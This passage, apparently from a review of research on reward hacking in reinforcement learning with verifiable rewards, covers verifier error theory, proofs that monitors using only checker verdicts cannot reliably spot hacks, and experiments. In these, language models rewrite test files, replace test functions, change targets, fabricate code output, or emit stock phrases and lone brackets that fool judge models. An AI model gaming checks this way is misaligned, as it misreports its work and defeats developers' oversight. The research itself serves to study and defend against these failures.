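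Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. Wrong responses die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative, while at zero the policy only drifts. The size of a positive $J$ affects only the speed. With $J=0.5$, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker but ends in the same place. This assumes that the starting model solves the problem at least occasionally, since GRPO can't reinforce a correct response it never samples.

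Rad and colleagues flipped rewards at random while training Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks, and accuracy changed direction at $J=0$, as predicted. Other results fit the formula less well. Gupta and Joshi describe a PPO study that flipped the rewards of whole questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped ($J=0.2$), against 75.9% without flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% ($J=0.4$), where the formula predicts only slower learning. With a KL penalty, the prediction changes to the share of wrong responses settling at a level above zero that depends on $J$, so longer training may not close the gap.

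### Two checkers with the same J

Suppose a policy solves a hard problem in 10 of 100 attempts, and two checkers with random errors grade the attempts. One checker accepts wrong answers at a rate of 0.05 and rejects correct answers at a rate of 0.25. The other checker has these two rates swapped.

| Checker | FPR | FNR | J | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | Average advantage if correct | Average advantage if wrong |
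|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 7.5 of 10 | 4.5 of 90 | +1.94 | −0.22 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 9.5 of 10 | 22.5 of 90 | +1.35 | −0.15 |

Under checker B, 70% of the accepted responses are wrong. The formula still predicts that the policy will learn to solve the problem, because B rejects three in four wrong responses, which gives wrong responses a negative advantage on average. The gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses is 44% larger under A, so the policy learns faster under A on this problem. On an easy problem with 90 correct attempts, it would learn faster under B by the same factor.

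Experiments on hard coding tasks match the theory. Gupta and Joshi report that at $J=0.3$, Rad and colleagues' runs scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Runs with clean rewards scored only 20.8, so the tasks were hard for this model.

Now suppose that checker B's false positives are systematic instead of random. A quarter of the wrong responses list every possible answer in boxes, and B accepts all of these lists and no other wrong response. FPR is still 0.25 and $J$ is still 0.70. But each list now gets an advantage of +1.46, slightly more than a correct response gets on average, because B still rejects 5% of correct responses. The other wrong responses get −0.69. Training therefore makes both lists and correct responses more common. The total share of wrong responses may fall at first, as the other kinds disappear. Meanwhile, FPR rises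 towards 1, and once lists are the only wrong responses left, $J$ is −0.05.

The value of 0.70 described the starting mix of responses. Rad and colleagues allow error rates to change during training, and their equation gives the direction of change at each moment, but they don't model what changes the rates. They also give every kind of wrong response the same chance of acceptance. With $J$ above zero, their model predicts that wrong responses spread out evenly over the kinds as their total shrinks, whereas a policy that settles on one hack concentrates its wrong responses in one kind.

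Some systematic errors don't grow like this. Zhang places ordinary leaky test suites well inside the region where $J$ is positive, and found that the share of reward going to false positives declined in one of three model families, as the formula predicts, and stayed flat in the other two.

### When hacks gain on correct responses

A second line of theory keeps track of which responses the checker accepts. Mroueh proves that GRPO with a KL penalty raises the probability of success above that of the reference model for any reward of 0 or 1. Success here means acceptance by the checker, so the proof covers a faulty checker as well as a perfect one. It assumes that each round of training finds the best possible policy, without clipping. That policy is

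$$\pi_n(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{A/\beta},$$

where $A$ is the advantage of an accepted or a rejected response under the previous policy, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty.

All accepted responses to a prompt have the same $A$, so this ideal update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Hacks and correct responses therefore keep the ratio they had in the reference model. In the earlier group of eight responses, with two correct and one hack, acceptance could rise from 3/8 towards 1 while a third of accepted responses remained hacks. The share of correct responses would rise from 25% and level off at about 67%.

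Real training adjusts weights that all responses share, so the ratio can change. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for exploitable errors the largest gap in the field. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) provides part of such a theory. It studies gradient flow, an idealised training run in which each step is exact and infinitely small. The run maximises acceptance by a fixed checker that never rejects a correct response, and it omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

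Let $p_G$ be the probability of a correct response and $p_H$ that of a hack, averaged over prompts. Acceptance is $p=p_G+p_H$, and the hacked share is $h=p_H/p$. Correctness is then $p_G=(1-h)p$, and it changes at the rate

$$\dot p_G=(1-h)\,\dot p-p\,\dot h.$$

The first term is the gain from accepting more responses, and the second is the loss from the shift towards hacks. Correctness falls when $p\,\dot h>(1-h)\,\dot p$. Acceptance never falls under gradient flow, so any drop in correctness comes with a rise in reward. Moya and colleagues prove that this inequality holds at some moment in a run exactly when the run passes through two policies that fit Skalse and colleagues' definition, with the later policy having more reward and less correctness.

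Correctness can rise even as hacks make up a growing share of accepted answers. If acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the hacked share rises from a third to 40%, correctness rises from 40% to 42%. If the hacked share instead rises to a half, correctness falls to 35%.

Whether the hacked share grows depends on how the three groups of responses (correct, hacked and rejected) share the model's weights. For each group, let $s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in which to move the weights to make that group more likely. The ratio of hacks to correct responses then changes according to

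$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G}=p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)}_{\text{leakage}}+\underbrace{h\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big],$$

with $G$ for correct responses, $H$ for hacks and $N$ for rejected responses.

Hack bias arises because the policy learns from its own samples. As hacks make up more of the accepted samples, the reward gradient points more towards hacks. The hack bias term is never negative and, other things being equal, increases with the hacked share, so hacking can reinforce itself.

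Correctness-to-hack leakage arises when a feature that separates correct responses from rejected ones is even more pronounced in hacks. For example, if many rejected responses contain no box, training favours writing boxes, which may help a response with 21 boxes more than a response with one. Leakage can also be negative. If correct responses differ from rejected ones in showing careful working, and hacks show none, training discourages hacks.

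With negative leakage, the hacked share grows only above a threshold. Moya and colleagues show this in a small simulation with eight prompts, 48 possible responses to each, and exact gradients. Leakage started at −1 and hack bias at four times the hacked share, so the initial threshold was 25%. When the hacked share started at 10%, acceptance and correctness improved together. When it started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50%, correctness fell throughout. Changing only the features of the rejected responses could cause or prevent an early decline from the 30% start, so the hacked share alone does not determine the outcome.

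An even simpler case has one response of each kind, each with its own adjustable score. The ratio changes at the rate $(1-p)(p_H-p_G)$, so whichever accepted response is more common becomes more common still relative to the other. Moya and colleagues caution that this follows from how the example sets up the policy, and that a neural network might behave differently.

### Three limits on using the checker's verdicts

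Moya and colleagues prove that no defence can be guaranteed to spot hacks in the training data and push against them using the checker's verdicts alone. In their proof, the defence has access to the complete training record, including every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient, but has no other information about correctness. Any labelling of the accepted responses as correct or hacked is therefore possible. Rejected responses are all wrong, and the checker, the prompts and the training procedure stay the same throughout.

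Two training runs can be identical even if every accepted response is correct in one and some are hacks in the other. If both start from the same model and make the same random choices, they sample the same first response. The same checker gives it the same verdict and the weights change in the same way, so every later step is identical too. A monitor that sees only the responses, verdicts and weights therefore raises the alarm in both runs or in neither. If the monitor uses randomness, its detection rate in the run with hacks equals its false alarm rate in the run without them.

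**Identification.** Knowing that hacks exist doesn't reveal which accepted responses are hacks. In any labelling that contains both correct responses and hacks, swapping the two labels on all accepted responses leaves the training record unchanged, and hacks still exist. A monitor's conclusion from that record about any accepted response is therefore right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so its chance of error is at least one half under at least one of them.

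**Control.** A method might reduce hacks without identifying each one. Moya and colleagues require such a method to make hacks less likely, whenever they have positive probability, without making correct responses less likely. Swapping the labels turns the hacks into correct responses and the correct responses into hacks. The method can't meet the requirement under both labellings, because it makes the same update under each, and that update would have to lower the probability of the original hacks under the first labelling but not under the second.

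### How far the premises hold

The audits found that real checkers reject some correct responses. Dropping the premise that checkers accept every correct response doesn't help the defender, because it adds possible labellings without removing those used in the proofs. But it does make it harder to tell whether a defence has worked. If the checker has no false negatives, fewer hacks with no loss of acceptance means more correct responses, but if it has some, correctness can fall even then, because the model may be producing fewer of the correct responses that the checker rejects.

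The proofs depend mainly on the assumption that the monitor has no outside knowledge. In the eight-response group, the swapped labelling counts a list of 21 boxes as a solution to the remainder problem and two worked solutions as failures. Anyone who understands the problem can rule that out. Moya and colleagues say that a monitor may succeed on a particular task, and that knowledge of the task can exclude the labellings the proofs rely on. The limits concern guarantees that hold for every possible labelling, which are stronger than most engineers need.

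Partial knowledge of which responses are hacks may not be enough, though. Suppose the policy gives three accepted responses equal probability, and we know only that exactly one is a hack. To guarantee that the hack becomes less likely, a method would have to lower the probability of all three, since any of them might be the hack. That would also lower the combined probability of the other two, so no method can guarantee to make the hack less likely without this side effect.

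Correcting the reward for the checker's error rates similarly can't separate a triggered hack from a correct answer, because it changes every accepted response's reward by the same amount. By the first equation of this section, subtracting FPR from the reward and dividing by $J$ recovers the true reward only on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests corrections based on estimated error rates. With artificial false positive and false negative rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the correction that uses both rates still worked when they were underestimated but did worse when they were overestimated. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested these corrections against exploitable false positives.

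The limits apply to masks and filters. A filter that drops groups in which every reward is the same, or gives less weight to prompts with high acceptance, treats accepted responses the same way whether they are correct or hacked, so it reduces hacks only in favourable circumstances. The same is true of masking the final-answer tokens in every response, because a token's position doesn't show whether the answer is right.

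A filter that drops responses with several different boxed answers also uses only the training record, but it relies on its designer's assumption about what correct answers look like. It can work as long as that assumption distinguishes the policy's hacks from correct answers. If the policy finds a hack with a single boxed answer, the filter cannot detect it.

The KL penalty falls under the same result, since it takes no account of correctness. It does limit how far the probability of hacks can move. For exact gradient flow that starts at the reference model, Moya and colleagues' bounds together give

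$$|p_H-p_{H,\text{ref}}|\le\sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{2\beta}},$$

where $p_0$ is the initial acceptance. With $p_0=3/8$ and $\beta=0.04$, the right-hand side is 2.8, which rules nothing out, because a probability can't change by more than 1. A larger $\beta$ tightens the bound, at the cost to valid solutions already described. Moya and colleagues' own remedy instead brings in correctness labels from audits of accepted responses.

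### A language model that starts with hacks

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to see whether reward and correctness diverge under ordinary GRPO updates. The model had to use a table in the prompt to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, giving a 12-digit answer. The checker compared only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right but at least one error in the first ten, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint instead of solving the task.

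Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% ended in a wrong pair. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty, using two prompts per round and eight responses per prompt. The results on test prompts are averages over five random seeds.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 69.5% | 99.4% |
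| Correctness | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacked share of accepted responses | 56.2% | 97.8% |

The results changed in the same direction for all five seeds. They were similar for a second starting mixture with 40% correct demonstrations and 40% hacks, where acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8% and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. In each run, 320 sampled responses were enough to remove nearly all correct behaviour.

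The fine-tuning had already taught the model to hack, so these runs don't show how a policy discovers a hack. Hacks outnumbered correct responses in both mixtures before GRPO began, by 39.1% to 30.5% in the first and 49.2% to 31.2% in the second, which is the condition for hacks to gain in the simplest version of the theory. Moya and colleagues did not try a language model that started with fewer hacks than correct responses, and the five seeds for each mixture shared one fine-tuned starting model. The runs are good evidence that GRPO can amplify an established hack until it displaces correct answers, but they don't test whether a hack would fade if it started below some threshold.

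## Experiments with planted loopholes

Researchers study how a policy discovers a hack by planting a known flaw in a checker and training a model that rarely or never exploits it at the start. Because they know the flaw, they can count hacks at every step and see when hacking begins. They can also repeat the run without the flaw, and a large difference between the two runs is good evidence that the flaw caused it. These experiments can't show how common such flaws are in ordinary training, because the researchers planted them.

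### Trigger words in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their checker compares the boxed answer with the exact result, but it also has one planted loophole, such as accepting any response that contains a particular word. Each run used DAPO for 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four responses per problem. The table gives pass@1, the share of single responses that are correct, on 500 new problems.

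| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Rejects correct responses that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |

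With the "python" trigger, Qwen ended up far less accurate than it was before training. The models learned to write Python code for the sum and then make up the output, since nothing runs the code. One such response to the sum above gave −33.054, but the correct answer is 79.637.

The "Certainly" loophole did less harm because a response can open with the word and still solve the sum. Once nearly every response contains the word and earns the reward, the advantages vanish and learning stops. The 10% tolerance stalled training in the same way. By about step 50, the policy had learned to answer within 10% of the correct value, so the checker accepted almost every wrong response.

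The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. Accepting a random half of wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by only 3.4 points. Egashira and colleagues also made a tolerance one-sided, so that it covered only answers above the right one or only those below it. This accepted fewer wrong answers than the full tolerance, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. A one-sided tolerance probably teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

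Policies also learned to avoid planted false negatives. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo evaded the language detector by inserting repetitive words. Both then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual.

The main pattern held across three random seeds, when Dr. GRPO replaced DAPO, and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for 250 steps.

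### Predicting which triggers do damage

"Certainly" and "python" differ in how well the responses that contain them solve the task. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the trigger's conditional advantage. To calculate it, take the $n$ sampled responses that contain the trigger $t$ and average the advantages $A^*_1,\dots,A^*_n$ that an always-correct checker would give them:

$$C(t)=\frac{A^*_1+A^*_2+\dots+A^*_n}{n}.$$ In the earlier group of eight responses to the remainder problem, such a checker gives the two correct responses +1.73 each and the six wrong ones −0.58 each. If a word appears in one correct and one wrong response, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58)/2 = +0.58. If it appears only in wrong responses, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

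Egashira and colleagues calculated this for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's responses. They then used about 60 of the phrases as triggers, one per training run, with each run lasting up to 300 steps. They give full figures for four of the triggers.

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
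| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | +0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | +0.011 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 0.02 |

Gupta and Joshi write that the drop in accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The outcomes for these four phrases don't follow the order of their products. The final reward rises as the product falls from +0.033 to −0.008, then collapses at −0.017. Egashira and colleagues never multiply the two factors, and the results are easier to understand if we consider them separately.

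A phrase with a positive conditional advantage tends to appear in correct work and spreads with it until nearly every response earns the reward and training stalls. A phrase with a negative conditional advantage tends to appear in failed attempts, and its effect depends on how common it is. "Reason step by" was common enough to take over, and the model ended up repeating its prompt without answering. "Let me verify" was about half as common and dropped out of use, so the run did about as well as one with an exact checker.

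The threshold in Moya and colleagues' theory may explain why rare phrases like "let me verify" disappear. If learning to answer correctly also makes a hack less likely, the hack grows only when it starts with a large enough share of the accepted responses. This may be a better explanation than Egashira and colleagues', which is that the true reward doesn't reinforce the phrases. The policy never trains on the true reward, and the flawed checker accepts every response with the phrase.

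How reliably a trigger works also matters. When "python" earned the reward for a wrong answer only 80% of the time, Qwen headed for collapse at first but recovered from about step 100, settling below the level it reached with the exact checker. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the trigger and training was only slightly delayed. Gupta and Joshi say that the conditional advantage is too low in this case, but it depends on the true reward, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger works.

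Comparing average rewards gives a simpler explanation. At the 80% setting, wrong responses with the trigger receive an average reward of 0.8, so solving problems honestly yields more reward only when accuracy exceeds 80%, which is close to the highest accuracy Qwen ever reached. At the 50% setting, accuracy has to exceed only 50%. Qwen needed little new skill to do this, because it already scored 53.3% before training when sampled at a lower temperature, which favours the model's most likely tokens.

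### A test file the policy can rewrite

The trigger rules are artificial, but coding agents often have write access to their tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) reproduces this situation with a number game in which the model must combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives two files. The solution file contains the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, and the test file contains the function that checks the expression. The model returns both files, and the reward depends on whether the returned test passes. The model can therefore change the target or rewrite the test to accept anything. The researchers also recorded the true reward, which checks the expression against the original numbers and target, but didn't use it for training.

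Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for a few hundred steps. Six got better at the game without hacking. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, and their true reward stopped rising at about the time hacking began. In the final evaluation, about 60% of the 3B model's responses were hacks, all of which changed the target. For example, when asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it tried three sums, changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, although 83 − 96/6 − 10 would have solved the original problem.

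*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same main hack in a separate run of the 3B model. The hack made up 25.4% of the output after 32 steps (about 8,000 sampled responses).

The prompt may encourage models to change the test, although most of them didn't. It asks for edited versions of both files and states that only a passing test earns the reward, so changing the test is close to following instructions.

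### Hacks in the demonstrations

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts at the game from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test. About 190 of these (1.2%) were hacks, which o4-mini produced without being asked to cheat. They used this data to fine-tune the six models that had not hacked, then ran GRPO again.

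Hacking was close to zero at the start of GRPO. It then rose to 80–90% of responses in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, while true reward fell. Hacking remained very rare in Llama-3.1-8B and stayed below 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. When the researchers removed the hacks from the demonstrations and repeated the run with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and true reward reached about 0.78. The few hacks in the demonstrations, rather than fine-tuning itself, therefore caused the later hacking in that model.

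The demonstrations also affected which hack the policy used. The fine-tuned 7B model almost always rewrote the test function to accept everything, while the 3B model, which had seen no demonstrations, always changed the target.

The share of hacks in the data seems to matter more than their number. Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 demonstrations in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with each set, even though the 5% set contained only 100 hacks. A larger set with about 190 hacks had left its hacking rate below 20%. The smaller sets also contained fewer honest solutions to train on, which could account for part of the difference.

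Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set, compared with the 60% it reached with no demonstrations. A mostly honest set of demonstrations may protect a model that would otherwise find a hack by itself.

Hacking also carried over to HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. The researchers tested three of the trained models on it and used another model to flag cheating among the solutions that passed the visible tests. The flagged share rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The flagged solutions typically returned stored answers to the visible tests, a trick the models didn't learn from Countdown-Code. The flags agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

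### A test function the policy can replace

A policy can learn a hack without demonstrations if it tries the hack by chance often enough. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, built a flawed grader for LeetCode programming problems to compare defences. The grader runs the model's code and then calls a function named `run_tests()`, which holds the tests. If the model's code defines a function with the same name, the grader calls that one instead. The prompt includes the function's name but not the fact that the model can replace it.

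Qwen3-4B tried this in only 0.09% of its responses before training. Each training step sampled 256 responses, 16 per problem, so an attempt should appear about every four or five steps. The untrained model succeeded in only about a fifth of its attempts on the training set. In a group where nothing else passes, a single successful hack gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, so even rare attempts can receive strong reinforcement.

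The policy began to hack regularly after about 80 to 100 steps of a 200-step run. By the end, 79% of its responses to test problems were hacks, and another 14% solved the problem but replaced the test function anyway. At least 93% would therefore have earned the reward, while between 14% and 21% were correct, up from about 12% before training. Models trained on the same problems without the flaw hacked in about 0% of responses. An independent run by Li and colleagues, who used the same environment to test audits, reached 24.2% hacks by step 80.

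Some of this hacking may come from confusion about what the grader requires. With a prompt that described what the test function should do, the hacking rate was only about 21%, though in a single run.

A policy's use of a hack can also decline and then rebound. Gupta and Joshi list an experiment from Wu's *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (2026), in which Phi-4-mini could rewrite the code that evaluated it. Its hacks failed at first and became rarer, then returned and succeeded. By the end, 99.9% of responses were hacks and pass@1 was 1.2%.

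### Corrupting one part of the reward at a time

The experiments so far judge the final answer or program, not whether the reasoning is sound. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can also grade the reasons. An access policy allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and authentication level. The model receives the policy, the request and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. An extractor lists the features that the explanation cites.

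The program can determine which features settle each decision by trying every combination of the others. The true reward is the F1 score of the cited features, with small deductions for excess length or a wrong decision, so it falls if the explanation omits a relevant feature or cites an irrelevant one.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with group-relative advantages and eight responses per step. Training started from a fine-tuned version of the model with a true reward of 0.731. Seven degraded checkers each get one part of the reward wrong. Where the table shows two figures, they come from two random seeds.

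| Checker | Fault | Measured reward at end of training | True reward on new policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features if the cited ones settle the decision | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Never penalises irrelevant features | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision but not the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |
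| Noisy extraction | Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Can't distinguish related features | 0.961, 0.975 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one of the policy's rules | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model as the extractor | 1.000 | 0.865 |

Only the sufficiency and recall-only checkers led to clear hacking. Under both, the policy learned to cite more features whether or not they mattered. In one response from late in training, it cited eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. This resembles boxing every number from 0 to 20. The recall-only checker, like the any-box extraction rule, doesn't penalise extra answers.

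With the outcome-only checker, almost every response stated the right decision, so all eight responses usually earned the same reward and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

Noisy extraction misread at least one feature in about 80% of responses. The policy did not learn to exploit these errors, because they were random, but its true reward still ended lower than it started. With 5% noise, the true reward rose to 0.821, close to the result with an exact checker. These runs did not test systematic misreadings.

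The outdated policy shows that a checker can give badly wrong scores and still train the model well. Its measured reward was far too low, but it usually ranked the eight responses correctly, and group-relative training depends mainly on the ranking. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measure a checker's selection error $s$, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They estimate the damage, which is the true reward lost relative to training with the exact checker, as

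$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u,$$

where $u$ is the share of steps in which the eight rewards differ. The constant $\beta$ is 1.81 for checkers that score too high on average and 0.77 for those that score too low. For the first sufficiency run, $s=0.209$ and $u=0.547$, so the predicted damage is 0.207. The measured damage was 0.204. The formula does worse on the outcome-only run, where it predicts 0.07 and the loss was 0.158.

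These constants come from fitting the same runs, which partly explains the close match. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and a second model, the sufficiency checker did damage in all ten comparisons, but the damage ranged from only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment.

The selection error also depends on which explanations the researchers compare. They included some that cited every feature, so they had already thought of the exploit that the policy later found. Such a comparison could leave out a hack that nobody anticipated.

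### Flaws that training leaves unused

Several planted flaws never led to much hacking. Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that accepted any response of a certain length. In most settings it accepted fewer than 30% of wrong answers throughout training, and the policy mainly learned more slowly. The "python" trigger had no visible effect on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct because the model never wrote the word.

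EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models trained on coding tasks learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for hacks. This was the case across the types of exploit and training settings tried, and when models received feedback on their first attempts.

The successful experiments produced hacking partly because their designs made discovery likely. Wong and colleagues picked problems hard enough to produce hacking in a reasonable number of steps. The phrases Egashira and colleagues used all appeared in at least 5% of responses before training. The 80 to 100 steps in the LeetCode environment are therefore not a general estimate of how long discovery takes.

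## Training runs with ordinary checkers

Researchers wrote or downloaded the checkers in these runs for normal use and didn't plant flaws in them, so the policy could exploit only the faults that were already there. In some runs, the policy ended up producing almost nothing but hacks, while in others hacking didn't grow over hundreds of steps. The outcome seems to depend mainly on whether a single trick works on every prompt.

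### Rule checkers and model checkers in mathematics

Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without instruction tuning, on DeepscaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. The rewards came from several of the checkers they had audited. One run used only the rule checker Math-Verify. Others used a hybrid, in which Math-Verify graded every response and a language model rechecked those that Math-Verify rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the model's responses to 1,000 training problems as an outside judge.

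| Source of the reward | Best average over six benchmarks | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | – |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | Close throughout |
| Math-Verify, then an untrained 1.5B reasoning model | 57.3 | Close throughout |
| Math-Verify, then the same model fine-tuned for checking | 55.6 | Close until about iteration 450 |

The last score comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect what happened later. After about 450 iterations, the training reward surged. GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy eventually fell steeply, benchmark accuracy dropped and training collapsed. Most of the hacks were either a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, or a long stretch of meaningless text. Hacking also occurred in training on general science questions and on Skywork-OR1, where the benchmark average fell from 58.7 to 55.5 with the fine-tuned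 checker.

Fine-tuning had raised this checker's precision and recall on a fixed set of responses, but it also made the checker easier to exploit. The hybrid design did not protect against this, because a lone bracket always fails the rule check and the hybrid then passes it to the language model, which a bracket can fool.

The audits found that GPT-4o also accepts some empty responses, so agreement with it can't rule out hacks that both checkers accept. This hardly matters for the run with Math-Verify alone, because a rule checker rejects a bare symbol. The run with the untrained model checker averaged 2.3 points higher on the benchmarks than the run with the rule checker, which is better evidence against hacking because a policy that had switched to hacks would not have solved more problems.

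The researchers also trained with xVerify-3B, a checker model that outputs a verdict without reasoning first. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the trained model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems was still rising at the end of the run.

### Why the policy exploited one checker and not the other

The untrained model checker had faults too. It accepted bare symbols about a quarter of the time in Huang and colleagues' tests, yet the policy never exploited this. They suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more specific explanation, which is that training can reinforce a hack only if the policy produces it and the checker accepts it. They combine the two conditions in a quantity called exposure:

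$$\text{exposure}=N\,\hat p\,\text{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show a certain pattern, and FPR is the share of those that the checker accepts. If 2% of 256 responses are lone brackets and the checker accepts 60% of these, the exposure is about three rewarded hacks per step.

Lyu and colleagues used existing model checkers without modifying them, and changed the policy instead. They took Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's own correct answers, replaced some of them with 14 kinds of empty or misleading response at different rates, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps. The fine-tuning therefore gave the policy a habit of triggering faults that the checkers already had.

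A pattern took hold in 12 of the 33 main runs that started this way. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It also had the highest false-positive rate in only six of them. The comparison covers both of Huang and colleagues' model checkers.

| | Fine-tuned checker | Untrained checker |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary answers | 0.979 | 0.933 |
| Accepts a lone bracket | 63% | 13% |
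| Accepts a stock opening phrase | 61% | 37% |
| Runs on hard problems in which hacking took hold | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The more accurate checker was again the more exploitable. For each random seed, training with either checker started from the same policy, so the difference in outcomes comes from the checkers, not the policy's strength.

Hacking spread only on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, even patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4 did not spread. This is probably because GRPO gives a larger advantage to accepted responses when they are rare. Lyu and colleagues put an accepted hack's advantage on hard problems at about 2.6 times its advantage on easy ones.

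In some runs, a second hack later replaced the first. Once most responses in a group use the same hack, the group's mean reward is close to that hack's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the checker accepts more often can gain a positive advantage on average. Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first hack but not the one that replaces it.

Without the planted examples, no pattern took hold in 300 steps. With them, each pattern that took hold first needed between 234 and 804 rewarded responses. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model matched any of the 14 patterns, so even a checker that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step on average. At that rate, reaching 234 would take thousands of steps, unless the rate rose during training.

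That estimate doesn't hold in other set-ups. Wong and colleagues' LeetCode runs started with an exposure of only about 0.05, yet the policy was hacking regularly within about 100 steps. Exposure may be a good way to rank the hacks within one run, but the number of rewards needed before the policy learns a hack varies with the model, the task and the training settings.

### Collapse onto a stock phrase

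Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a run in which a policy stopped attempting its task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from a web collection, with four responses per question. They used REINFORCE with normalised rewards, a simpler relative of GRPO. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, saw the question, the response and the reference answer.

During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Afterwards, the researchers gave the policy 5,000 other questions. Its entire response was "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases, and the remaining responses were similar phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The judge accepted about 90% of them.

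The judge was a capable model, with ten times as many parameters as the policy, and it agreed with human graders on ordinary responses about as well as GPT-4o did. Yet in Zhao and colleagues' tests, it accepted a colon 87% of the time on the MATH benchmark. Huang and colleagues tested the same 72B model with a different prompt, and it accepted bare symbols only 0.4% of the time. An audit can therefore miss the problem unless it uses the exact prompt that the judge will have in training.

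The run also had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. The penalty rose as divergence from the starting model surged during the collapse, but it didn't prevent the collapse. Zhao and colleagues contrast this run with another that didn't collapse, but they don't say how often such collapses happen.

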